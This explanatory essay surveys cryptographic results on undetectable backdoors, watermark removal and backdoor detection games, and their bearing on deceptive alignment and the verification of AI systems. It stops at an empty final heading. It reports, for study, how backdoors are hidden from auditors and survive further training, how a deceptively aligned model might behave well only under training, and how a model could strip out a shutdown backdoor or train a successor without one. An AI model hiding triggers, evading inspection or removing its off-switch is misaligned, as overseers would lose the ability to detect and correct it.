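# What cryptographic results on backdoors and watermarks show about theory in AI safety

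## The three results and the question they bear on

Developers build modern AI systems by training networks of simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. The result often works very well, but developers don't write the rules it follows, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do on an untried input. AI alignment, the field that tries to make such systems act as people intend, has therefore developed mostly through experiment. Researchers train a model, test it, change something and test again.

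Theoretical computer scientists prove theorems about what any algorithm can do in a given amount of time, including algorithms that no one has invented yet. People disagree about whether we can learn anything from such theorems about the safety of trained AI systems, and three works come up often in that debate.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient test reveals it. For some simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who can read every weight.

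The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which accompanies a technical paper, uses backdoors as a stand-in for models that behave well only during training. The center proved that under certain conditions a defender with unlimited computing time can detect a backdoor when it is used, and that a defender with limited computing time sometimes cannot.

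Watermarks are hidden statistical marks that let a detector recognise a model's output. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman, Barak and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker with two kinds of tool can remove any such mark without making the output worse.

### Backdoors, triggers and watermarks

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, and the accuracy is fine. But the firm has altered the model so that an applicant who changes a few bits of the application in the right way, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, always gets the loan. The alteration is a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on the rest. The doctored application is a trigger, an input (or a change to an input) that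 activates the backdoor.

Whether the bank can find the backdoor depends partly on its access to the model and its computing time. With black-box access it can only submit applications and read the decisions, while white-box access gives it the model's full description, including the weights. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered model from an honest one noticeably better than by guessing. It is statistically undetectable if no algorithm, however long it runs, can tell the two apart by more than a stated margin.

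The bank could also wait until an application arrives and then judge whether that input is a trigger. This is dynamic detection. Static detection means judging the model before use, without any particular input. The distinction matters for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves badly when it finds signs that it is not. In that case, those signs act as the trigger, although no outside firm has planted a backdoor.

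The theorem of Zhang and colleagues concerns only strong watermarks, defined as those that no efficient attacker can remove without a clear loss of quality. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes, such as copying or small edits. Zhang and colleagues point out that weak watermarks still have uses, such as keeping AI-written text out of training data.

### How a cryptographic proof works

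Cryptographers can rarely prove outright that a scheme resists every efficient attack, so they prove that anyone who broke it could also solve a mathematical problem for which many people have tried and failed to find an efficient solution. The belief that no efficient solution exists, which is unproved but well tested, is called a hardness assumption.

A toy backdoor shows the reasoning. Take a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A dishonest trainer picks a long random number s, computes t = f(s), and adds a line to an honest model so that it flips its decision whenever the input x satisfies f(x) = t. The altered model contains t but not the trigger s. Suppose someone had a fast method for finding triggers in models like this. They could then reverse f on any value t by building a model around t and running the method to find an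 x with f(x) = t. This would contradict the assumption that f is infeasible to reverse, so if that assumption holds, no such method exists.

An inspector with white-box access would notice the extra line and know that the model had a backdoor, but not what opens it, while one with black-box access would notice nothing. Hiding a backdoor's presence from someone who reads the weights takes much more mathematics and stronger assumptions. The black-box result needs an assumption that is about as safe as any in cryptography. As Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains, any one-way function yields the digital signatures that the construction needs, so the result holds if cryptography of any kind is possible.

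### What a proof of existence leaves open

The existence of a model with an undetectable backdoor does not imply that most trained models have one, or that no detector works on the models we train. Suppose that laboratories train 10,000 models by ordinary means, and ten of them pick up a backdoor by accident. Each of the ten has a crude trace of it, such as one weight a hundred times larger than its neighbours. A cryptographer then builds one more model by hand, with an undetectable backdoor. Only one trained model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a detector that looks for oversized weights finds all ten. The cryptographer's proof would be the same if most trained models had backdoors that no detector could find.

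A worst-case result is a theorem about the hardest instance that could exist, which may not resemble the typical one. Roughgarden's *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (2018) describes worst-case analysis as a "specific modeling choice", in which a theorist summarizes an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. Other summaries can rank the same algorithms differently.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove somewhat more than the existence of undetectable backdoors. They compare honest training with tampered training and prove that no efficient algorithm can tell which produced a given model. A customer whose supplier cheats in this way should therefore expect not to detect the backdoor. The proof doesn't show how often suppliers cheat, or whether anything similar arises when nobody does. The watermark theorem is instead a universal claim about schemes that meet its assumptions,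 so the argument over it is about whether real attackers and real texts meet them.

### Aaronson's collection of vignettes

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has spent several years looking for a use for theory in alignment. In *OpenAI!*, which announced his leave to work at OpenAI in 2022, he asked what computational complexity could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want, and replied, "I don't know the answer either."

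Three years later Aaronson still had no systematic answer. *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk Aaronson gave in October 2025 to a workshop of Britain's AI Security Institute, described progress in the field as "almost entirely empirical". The fear is that methods supported only by experiment will fail against a system much more intelligent than its makers. Aaronson offered "a collection of vignettes", problems where theory has helped or might. They include watermarks, backdoors, how much an efficient algorithm can learn from a network's weights beyond what it could learn by querying the network, and why models often cope with inputs unlike any in their training data.

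One of the vignettes shows why a systematic answer is hard to find. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak but honest checker can force a powerful, untrustworthy machine to tell the truth. Those proofs apply only to claims stated mathematically, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice" that way. Aaronson suspects that finding such a statement is 90 percent of the problem.

### Papers that infer general limits

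Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from complexity theory. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that alignment by machine learning is impossible in principle and offers five "pillars" of proof. The most relevant one here is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every assignment of true and false to its variables. Nobody knows an efficient general method for doing that. Yao proves this pillar by turning an arbitrary formula into a system that is safe exactly when the formula is always true, so a fast way to check safety would also be a fast way to check formulas.

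The systems in that proof come from formulas that a theorist chose, not from training. Yao anticipates this objection and replies that worst cases are what matter for advanced AI, because a capable system searches for edge cases, may deceive its testers, and may do irreversible harm the first time it fails. These are good reasons to care about the worst *input* to a given model, but the theorem is about the worst *model*. A particular model can still have a short proof that it is safe on every possible input, and a model that answers "no" to everything is an extreme example.

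Yao also claims that the hardness persists when a small error rate is tolerated, and that a tolerance of one in a billion, the sort of figure high-stakes engineering demands, falls inside the hard region. But Yao's own formula puts the edge of that region at about 2 to the power of minus m, up to a constant in the exponent, where m measures how expressive the system is. If that constant is one, the edge drops below one in a billion at m = 30 and keeps falling as systems grow, which leaves a tolerance of one in a billion outside the hard region. Plain testing at that tolerance takes many inputs but is feasible. Three billion independent test inputs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. This requires the test inputs to resemble the inputs in use, and for a deceptively aligned model they do not.

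A paper first posted in March 2026 reaches its limit by another route. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for certifying alignment can have all of the following properties:

- soundness, so that it never passes a misaligned system;
- completeness, so that it never rejects an aligned one;
- tractability, so that it runs in polynomial time.

Part of the argument rests on results showing that verifying properties of neural networks is NP-hard, which again concerns the hardest networks. The other part is meant to hold however much computing power the verifier has. Agarwal explains it with a model that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold. The model counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that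 queries the model finitely many times may never test an input on which they differ.

That is correct for a verifier with black-box access. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the model as input, and this model consists of a single number. The verifier can read that number and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and tractable. The proof is based on counting queries to the model and doesn't account for what a verifier could learn by reading the weights.

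Agarwal's experiment has a similar problem. A fast, sound method of bounding a network's outputs certified a small trained network on 49 percent of the region where it should be safe and was inconclusive on larger portions. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem. But the network has only two inputs and one layer of 32 hidden units, which divide the plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value lies at a corner, and a laptop can instantly get an exact answer by checking the corners. This network is therefore easy to verify, even though verification is hard for networks in general. Nobody has such a shortcut for a frontier language model, but that reflects the limits of present methods, and the theorem does not prove that a shortcut is impossible.

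Agarwal concedes that undecidability, the strongest form of the result, does not apply to language models with fixed context windows and finite precision, and that existing tools already achieve any two of the three properties. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) also contains a theorem of much the same form, which rules out any universal procedure that is infallible, complete and tractable. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, relies on Yao and Agarwal to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, but calls their theorems "general worst-case results" and grants that particular systems may be easy to verify.

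### The case against worst-case theorems

Sceptics of theory can point to its poor record of prediction. In 1993 Blum and Rivest showed that training even a network with two layers and three nodes is NP-hard (O'Reilly, *The hard thing about deep learning*). Anyone who took that theorem as a forecast would have given up on neural networks, but engineers now train networks with billions of weights. Roughgarden (2019) lists neural-network training among the problems for which worst-case analysis is "too crude" to give useful guidance.

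*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains where such forecasts go wrong. It responds to a proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that nobody can feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. The proof shows that every learning method fails on some source of data. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured source, and the proof uses no fact about it. Every step would still hold if human behaviour were replaced with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, yet networks learned to classify ImageNet years ago. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a logical puzzle intractable because puzzles of its general type are, without checking whether it belongs to an easy subtype. Guerzhoy is writing about learning, not alignment, and does not claim to show that learning human behaviour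 is feasible. But the objection also applies to verification with little change, because a hardness proof about all networks must use some fact about trained networks before it applies to them.

There is also evidence that training avoids most of the bad networks that exist. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a different argument, that AI systems will probably scheme because there are more ways to be a schemer than not, but its examples also bear on typicality. In one, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. Almost every function that fits those 992 sums is wrong on nearly all the others, yet training finds one that adds. In another, taken from Tom Goldstein and colleagues, researchers searched for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but do little better than chance on new data. They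 found many close to the network that ordinary training reaches, which scored 98.5 percent on new data.

This is strong evidence about average behaviour, but a backdoor does not show up in average behaviour, so the bank's loan model would pass all of these tests. According to course notes from MIT, accuracy measures how a model does on average and can hide a failure on the particular input one cares about. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, gives the same reason for the Alignment Research Center's interest in worst cases, since current training methods improve average performance and guarantee little beyond it. The argument from typical networks fails when someone chooses the model in order to do harm, because the attacker has no reason to pick a typical one.

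Some theorists have changed the question instead. Nayebi (2025), in slides for an alignment conference of the same British institute, looks for barriers that remain even in best-case settings, and then for practical ways around them. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies networks with random weights. The conjecture grew out of work by Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center. It concerns networks that never produce a certain bad output on any input, which would be a very unlikely coincidence if the weights were random. Christiano guesses that the weights of such a network nearly always contain a reason for this that someone could write down and check efficiently. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out for which kinds of random network the question makes sense, but they have not settled the conjecture.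 Aaronson doubts it, and expects that a network that avoids the bad output will usually do so for some "totally inscrutable" reason.

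## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from inspection

### Honest training, backdoored training and a key

In the bank example, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine that the firm later sells loan applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank wants a test that exposes the backdoor before it accepts the model.

The formal definition uses three algorithms. Honest training takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. Backdoored training takes the same examples and returns a classifier and a secret key. Activation takes an input and the key, and returns a slightly changed input that the backdoored classifier puts in the opposite category. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of classifier apart. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary inputs, or the bank's accuracy test would detect the backdoor. The definition does not compare what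 the key holder can do with what anyone else can do, an omission that became important later.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

A digital signature is a string of bits attached to a message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce it. The first construction builds this check into the classifier. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. The trainer keeps the secret key and can turn any input into a trigger by overwriting a small part of it.

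The trainer can plant this backdoor in any classifier without the training data. An inspector who can only query the model would have to forge a digital signature to detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, even with the model's full description, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

A simpler version, presented as a warm-up, replaces the signature with a checksum. The model computes n bits from the input and compares them with n secret random bits, so a given input matches with probability 2^-n. If n = 128, there are about 3 × 10^38 possible values for the secret bits. An inspector who tries a billion inputs a second for a century makes about 3 × 10^18 guesses, so the chance of hitting even one trigger is about 10^-20. But anyone who reads the checksum model's weights can find the secret bits and make triggers at will.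 The signature version contains only the public key, and someone who has seen many triggers still can't make a new one.

An inspector with white-box access can find the checking circuit but not the triggers, as with the toy backdoor built from a one-way function. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), the notes of a lecture by one of the 2022 authors, also describes a simple remedy, overwriting the part of each input that could hold a signature before the model sees it. The defender has to know which part that is, and the model has to work without the information it contained. The bank, for example, might round the requested amount.

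### A backdoor in the random numbers

Hiding from someone who reads the weights is easier if honest weights look random anyway. The second construction uses random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht published in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds up the results, adds a random shift and takes a cosine. Training leaves those weights alone and adjusts only how the cosines combine into the decision:

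h(x) = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ are the random weights of unit i, bᵢ is its shift, and wᵢ is the trained weight on its output.

The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm as written but tampers with the random numbers. They pick a secret vector s and draw each gᵢ so that it looks like bell-curve noise, except that gᵢ · s is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and the decision flips unless the sum was extremely close to zero.

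Telling these weights from weights without a backdoor is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers trust those problems enough to use them as the basis for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. An inspector who has all the weights, the training data and even the random numbers can therefore still be unable to tell the difference. Making the firm prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data doesn't help unless the customer also controls the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly. That could work when the firm only rents out computing power, but it is much harder when the customer is also paying for the firm's expertise.

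For inputs with a million coordinates, the construction allows a trigger that changes only 100 of them, although the backdoor's protection then depends on the hardness of a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions instead of a million. The trigger is also easy to steal, because the same vector s is added to every input. A customer can find s by subtracting their original application from the altered version, and can then set up a rival service.

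The proof's main restriction is that it covers only networks with a single hidden layer of random features. A companion construction for ReLUs, another common type of unit, is also limited to one hidden layer and rests on a different hardness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether any backdoor in a natural training method can be both invisible to someone who reads the weights and impossible to copy from examples.

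### Further training and noisy copies

Training a model a little more can fail completely to remove a backdoor that the customer can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one about three times as large that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes. The new network contains three copies of the old one and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how small changes in it affect the output, and here that effect is always zero, so every weight stays as it was.

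A customer who tried to adapt such a network to new data would find that training didn't change it, which is suspicious. The backdoor in the signature construction persists less conspicuously. On inputs without a valid signature, the checking circuit always gives the same answer, so in most natural versions further training should leave it unchanged. Neither argument covers other kinds of interference, such as deleting parts of the network. Whether the random-features backdoor can survive further training is an open question.

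Another defence averages the model's outputs over many copies of the input with random noise added. If a trigger changes the input only slightly, the averages for the original and changed inputs cover nearly the same points, so they must be nearly equal. This holds however maliciously the trainer built the model. Averaging also makes the model less accurate, because it blurs real distinctions between inputs.

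The theorem bounds both effects. Suppose outputs run from −1 to 1, inputs have 10,000 coordinates, and a trigger moves an input by a distance of 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each coordinate guarantees that the trigger changes the output by less than 0.1. But the bound on the added error also stays below 0.1 only if the true answer changes by less than 1/80,000 when an input moves by 1. This is a worst-case bound, and a customer can measure the actual loss of accuracy.

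The defence also depends on guessing the size of the trigger. A trainer who knows how much noise the customer will add can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker who cares about one particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near it, with no noticeable effect on overall accuracy. The model will then give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies of that input.

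### What the 2026 correction leaves standing

In October 2025 Aaronson mentioned that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had pointed out "technical issues" with the 2022 paper. A published account followed in July 2026. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa) reports that in the lattice-based construction, the one for random Fourier features, someone without the key can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples (small changes to an input that flip the model's decision) than the key provides. The paper credits Christ and Gunn with the observation.

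The tampered networks are still provably indistinguishable from honest ones if the lattice problems are hard, and adding s still flips the decision. But the key no longer gives its owner any special power, because outsiders can get the same effect without it. Goldwasser and colleagues had written that their backdoored inputs require a secret known only to the trainer and the trainer's friends, unlike natural adversarial examples, which anyone might exploit. That contrast does not hold for this construction.

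Undetectability by itself then means very little. The outsider's method must fool honest networks of this type about as well, because otherwise anyone could detect tampering by checking whether the method worked. The customer would therefore have been no safer with an honest supplier. If the method works on every input, a trainer could even satisfy the 2022 definition by training honestly, keeping a copy of the classifier as the "key", and using the outsider's method for activation. That backdoor would be undetectable because the classifier would be an honestly trained one.

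The correction does not affect the signature construction, whose proof also covers what people without the key can do. Even with that construction, how much danger the backdoor adds depends on how hard the original classifier was to fool.

### Collisions in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues build the missing comparison into their own theorem. It applies to networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

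- The first layer is a random matrix with bell-curve entries. It compresses n inputs into a smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers can't stretch or shrink distances by more than a limited factor.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as the brightness levels of pixels.

Their backdoor produces collisions, pairs of distant inputs to which the network gives almost the same output, rather than flipping labels. The trainer picks a secret vector z, with every entry +1 or −1, and then draws the first layer so that it maps z almost exactly to zero. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes what the later layers receive. In a system that recognises images by comparing such outputs, collisions could cause false matches or hide real ones. The 2026 lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also present the random-features backdoor in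 this form, with gᵢ · s close to a whole number, so that the cosines stay almost the same.

The first part of the theorem bounds the statistical distance between tampered and honest networks at order √(m/n), which limits how well any test can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing time. The second part concerns backdoor strength, which compares the gap between outputs that the key holder can achieve with the smallest gap that any efficient outsider can achieve. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its owner a power nobody else has. Under standard lattice assumptions, the strength grows as 2^(n/m).

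For n/m = 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength about 10^30. These figures leave out logarithmic factors in the distance and a divisor in the strength. The divisor can be large because it grows with the size of the network and with how unevenly the later layers scale distances. If a network compresses a million input values to 10,000 numbers and uses a common activation function at its default setting, the guaranteed strength drops to about 1 after a dozen layers, though the true strength may be much greater.

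A distance of 0.1 isn't negligible by cryptographic standards. An inspector who receives an honest or a tampered network with equal probability can guess right at most about 55 percent of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, adding up the squares of the first layer's entries, gets close to this limit. If an auditor ran the test on a thousand networks from the same cheating supplier, the average result would differ from the value expected for honest networks by about two standard deviations.

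Honest networks of this type also contain strong collisions, but the key is still useful here because, under the lattice assumptions, nobody can find these collisions efficiently. The trainer knows one only because they chose z before choosing the matrix.

The experiments are small. For matrices that compress 100 inputs to 10, 20 or 30 numbers, the planted vector gave an output hundreds of millions of times smaller than any that three other algorithms found. This backdoor is far stronger than the theorem guarantees at those sizes, and Bogdanov and colleagues explain that backdoors this strong are not statistically undetectable, though they may still be computationally undetectable. They also trained a network that compresses small pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and a simple classifier using its output reached about 89 percent accuracy. The constraints therefore allow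 useful learning, but √(256/784) is more than 0.5, so the theorem gives little assurance that a backdoor in that network would be undetectable.

### What auditors can still hope for

Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding model suppliers accountable. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume that it may have a backdoor. The signature construction strongly supports this conclusion for auditors with only black-box access, and it also limits what they can certify. If a future training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, a dishonest trainer could add a signature check to one of them so that a small change to any input would flip its decision. No efficient query-based test could distinguish the altered classifier from the original.

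The case against white-box auditing is weaker. The 2022 proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and the lattice-based proof no longer shows that the key gives its holder an advantage. The 2026 theorem applies to deep networks, but only those with a frozen random first layer, and it yields collisions instead of chosen answers. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) cover richer models, including language models, by using program obfuscation, which hides a program's workings while letting it still run. However, even their honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) target image classifiers closer to those used in practice, with different assumptions and forms of evidence.

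Whether a backdoor can be hidden also depends on how the attacker installs it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such a backdoor works only if the training process can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. The theorem also doesn't cover the 2022 constructions, because their trainer controls the randomness or the model itself.

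Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient input filter can tell from harmless ones.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper ends its case against detection by calling for defences that don't depend on it. Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues worked on such defences, using an analogy from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper. People can't see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

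The method goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, wrapping around like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85 cubed). Repeating this with 101 values of u and taking the most common result reduces the chance of error to about 1 percent or less, without the user ever learning which inputs cause errors.

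A backdoored model is likewise right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. If the correct answers follow a known pattern, the user can work out the answer for a suspect input from the model's answers at random points elsewhere. For a linear pattern, the user picks two random points on a line through the suspect input and extrapolates from the model's answers there to the suspect input. The user repeats this several times and takes the median result. This has an advantage over adding noise near the input because an attacker can't prepare for points chosen at random.

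The guarantee requires nothing of the model except good accuracy, which the user can test. It also requires the correct answers to lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. The basic linear method magnifies ordinary errors. With 100 input features, an answer reliable to within 0.1 requires a model accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. A second version reduces the magnification if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe these results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. People mostly use large networks for tasks where no simple formula fits, and nobody has shown that those tasks have enough structure for the method.

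### A hidden off-switch

Aaronson suggests that developers could train a model with a backdoor that shuts it down when it receives a secret phrase. They could hide the phrase so that even the model, examining its own weights, could not find it in any feasible time. Bogdanov and colleagues propose another benign use, in which a trainer proves authorship of a network by revealing z and anyone can check the claim with two queries.

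Aaronson points out that an undetectable backdoor used as an off-switch may still be removable. Without finding the trigger phrase, a model could surround itself with code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor with the same goals and no off-switch. Methods for removing backdoors make the problem worse, because one that worked on any backdoor would also remove an off-switch.

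The existing constructions don't provide such a switch either. A signature check would keep the phrase secret in any model, but a model able to read its own weights could find the checking circuit and delete it. Aaronson therefore asks theorists to define a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up capabilities that serve its goals.

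## Proofs about catching a backdoor in use, and the analogy with deceptive alignment

### Ordinary training in the attacker's role

The 2022 proofs are about dishonest suppliers, but the Alignment Research Center is more worried about deceptive alignment. Its post compares the original model to a robustly aligned model, which behaves well in and out of training, and the backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one. The backdoor trigger corresponds to a "defection trigger", an input with clues that training is over. In both cases, the good and bad models behave alike on nearly all ordinary inputs and very differently on a few others.

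The main weakness of the analogy is that an attacker inserts a backdoor, while deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training. The center therefore has to treat the training process as an adversary. It acknowledges that an adversary with no constraints always wins, and that any particular constraint a theorist imposes may not hold in real training.

The 2022 paper suggests that inspecting a model in advance may be hopeless, so the center turns to dynamic detection, which a developer could do by running a monitor alongside the model. The post conflates two constructions from the 2022 paper. It describes a digital signature scheme, built into random Fourier features, that stays hidden from someone reading the weights, but only the random-features backdoor, which uses no signatures, is hidden in that way. The center's theorems don't depend on either construction.

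### The detection game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind the post, defines detection as a game. Both players know which class of yes-or-no functions the game uses, such as all networks of a certain shape.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
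3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function g from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or g with the trigger. The defender has to tell which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can try it on as many random inputs as they like, but never gets to compare f and g.

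Defence would be impossible if the first two steps were reversed. One example is the class of functions that answer yes on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could let f be the function that answers yes on the trigger, and g one that answers yes on some other random input. Replacing f with g removes a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given f or g, the defender would receive a function with a single yes in a random place and an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing at random. An attacker who picked the trigger could do the same.

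Under the actual rules, f is chosen first, so the one input on which it answers yes is almost certainly not the trigger. The attacker then has to choose the g that answers yes on the trigger, and the defender wins by raising the alarm whenever the answer is yes.

### A defender with unlimited time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output yes for every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give any single number either label but can't give yes to 3 and no to 5. Learning a function from a class with a higher VC dimension takes more examples. The center puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly the number of weights.

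Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a sample of random inputs, trains a new predictor on them, and uses it to predict the output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output. This works because a small enough sample probably misses all the altered inputs, so the predictor learns the original function, which disagrees with the backdoored one on the trigger.

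Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, the attacker alters one input in a million, and each predictor learns from about 250,000 examples. A predictor's examples then include an altered input at most 25 percent of the time. By a classical theorem on prediction, a predictor trained on unaltered answers errs on a random input at most 0.4 percent of the time (1,000/250,000). A false alarm requires more than half of the predictors to be wrong about the same input, which happens less than 0.8 percent of the time. With enough predictors voting, the defender also misses fewer than 2 percent of triggers.

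The guarantee fails if the attacker can alter one input in a thousand. To have a good chance of avoiding altered inputs, a sample could contain only a few hundred examples, too few to learn a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. No other method would work either, because the attacker can pick 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, give them random labels, and flip the label of whichever one becomes the trigger. The altered labelling is also random, so the defender can do barely better than guess.

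### A defender with limited time

The predictor in that theorem takes exponential time, so the defence is not practical. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from random examples. For any such class, the defender can use that algorithm in the vote instead of the predictor, which makes the defence efficient too.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if certain cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence is possible for Boolean circuits in general, which can express about as much as neural networks can. The most important tool is an indistinguishability obfuscator, which scrambles a program without changing what it does, so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

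The attacker begins with a pseudorandom function, a program that uses a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The original function f is an obfuscated copy of this program. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they puncture the key, which means modifying it so that it works on every other input but gives no hint of the correct output on the trigger. They then add a line that returns the wrong output on the trigger, and obfuscate the resulting program to get g.

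We can see why this fools the defender by considering a third program, which has the punctured key and a line storing the right answer. It behaves exactly like f, so no efficient defender can tell the two apart once the attacker has obfuscated them. The third program differs from g only in the stored answer, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell which answer is right. So no efficient defender can tell f from g, even with the whole program and the trigger.

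Many classes lie between these extremes, and for some of them defence is easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf k questions deep receives one input in 2^k. If the original tree and the attacker's altered tree disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two leaves. An attacker who may change the answers to very few inputs therefore needs at least one of those leaves to be deep. The deep leaf is usually in the altered tree, because the attacker fixed the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, and random inputs seldom reach deep leaves.

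The defender can therefore check the depth each input reaches. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and an attacker who can alter fewer than one input in ten billion, the defender can succeed by raising the alarm whenever an input passes through 17 or more questions. False alarms occur less than 1 percent of the time, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

That makes defence faster than any learning algorithm could be, although decision trees may still be efficiently learnable in this setting. To show that a class can be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, Christiano and colleagues had to use an artificial class made of random functions, and they call finding a natural example a central challenge.

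The depth check is what they call a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer rather than training a replacement. Such defences can fail too. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that disagrees with a very simple one on a single input, yet on random inputs each gate receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A monitor looking for unusual signals at individual gates would therefore miss the backdoor. A simpler version of the same formula has a part that switches on for only a tiny fraction of inputs, so a defender might do better by rewriting the formula first.

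### Whether the results carry over to deceptive alignment

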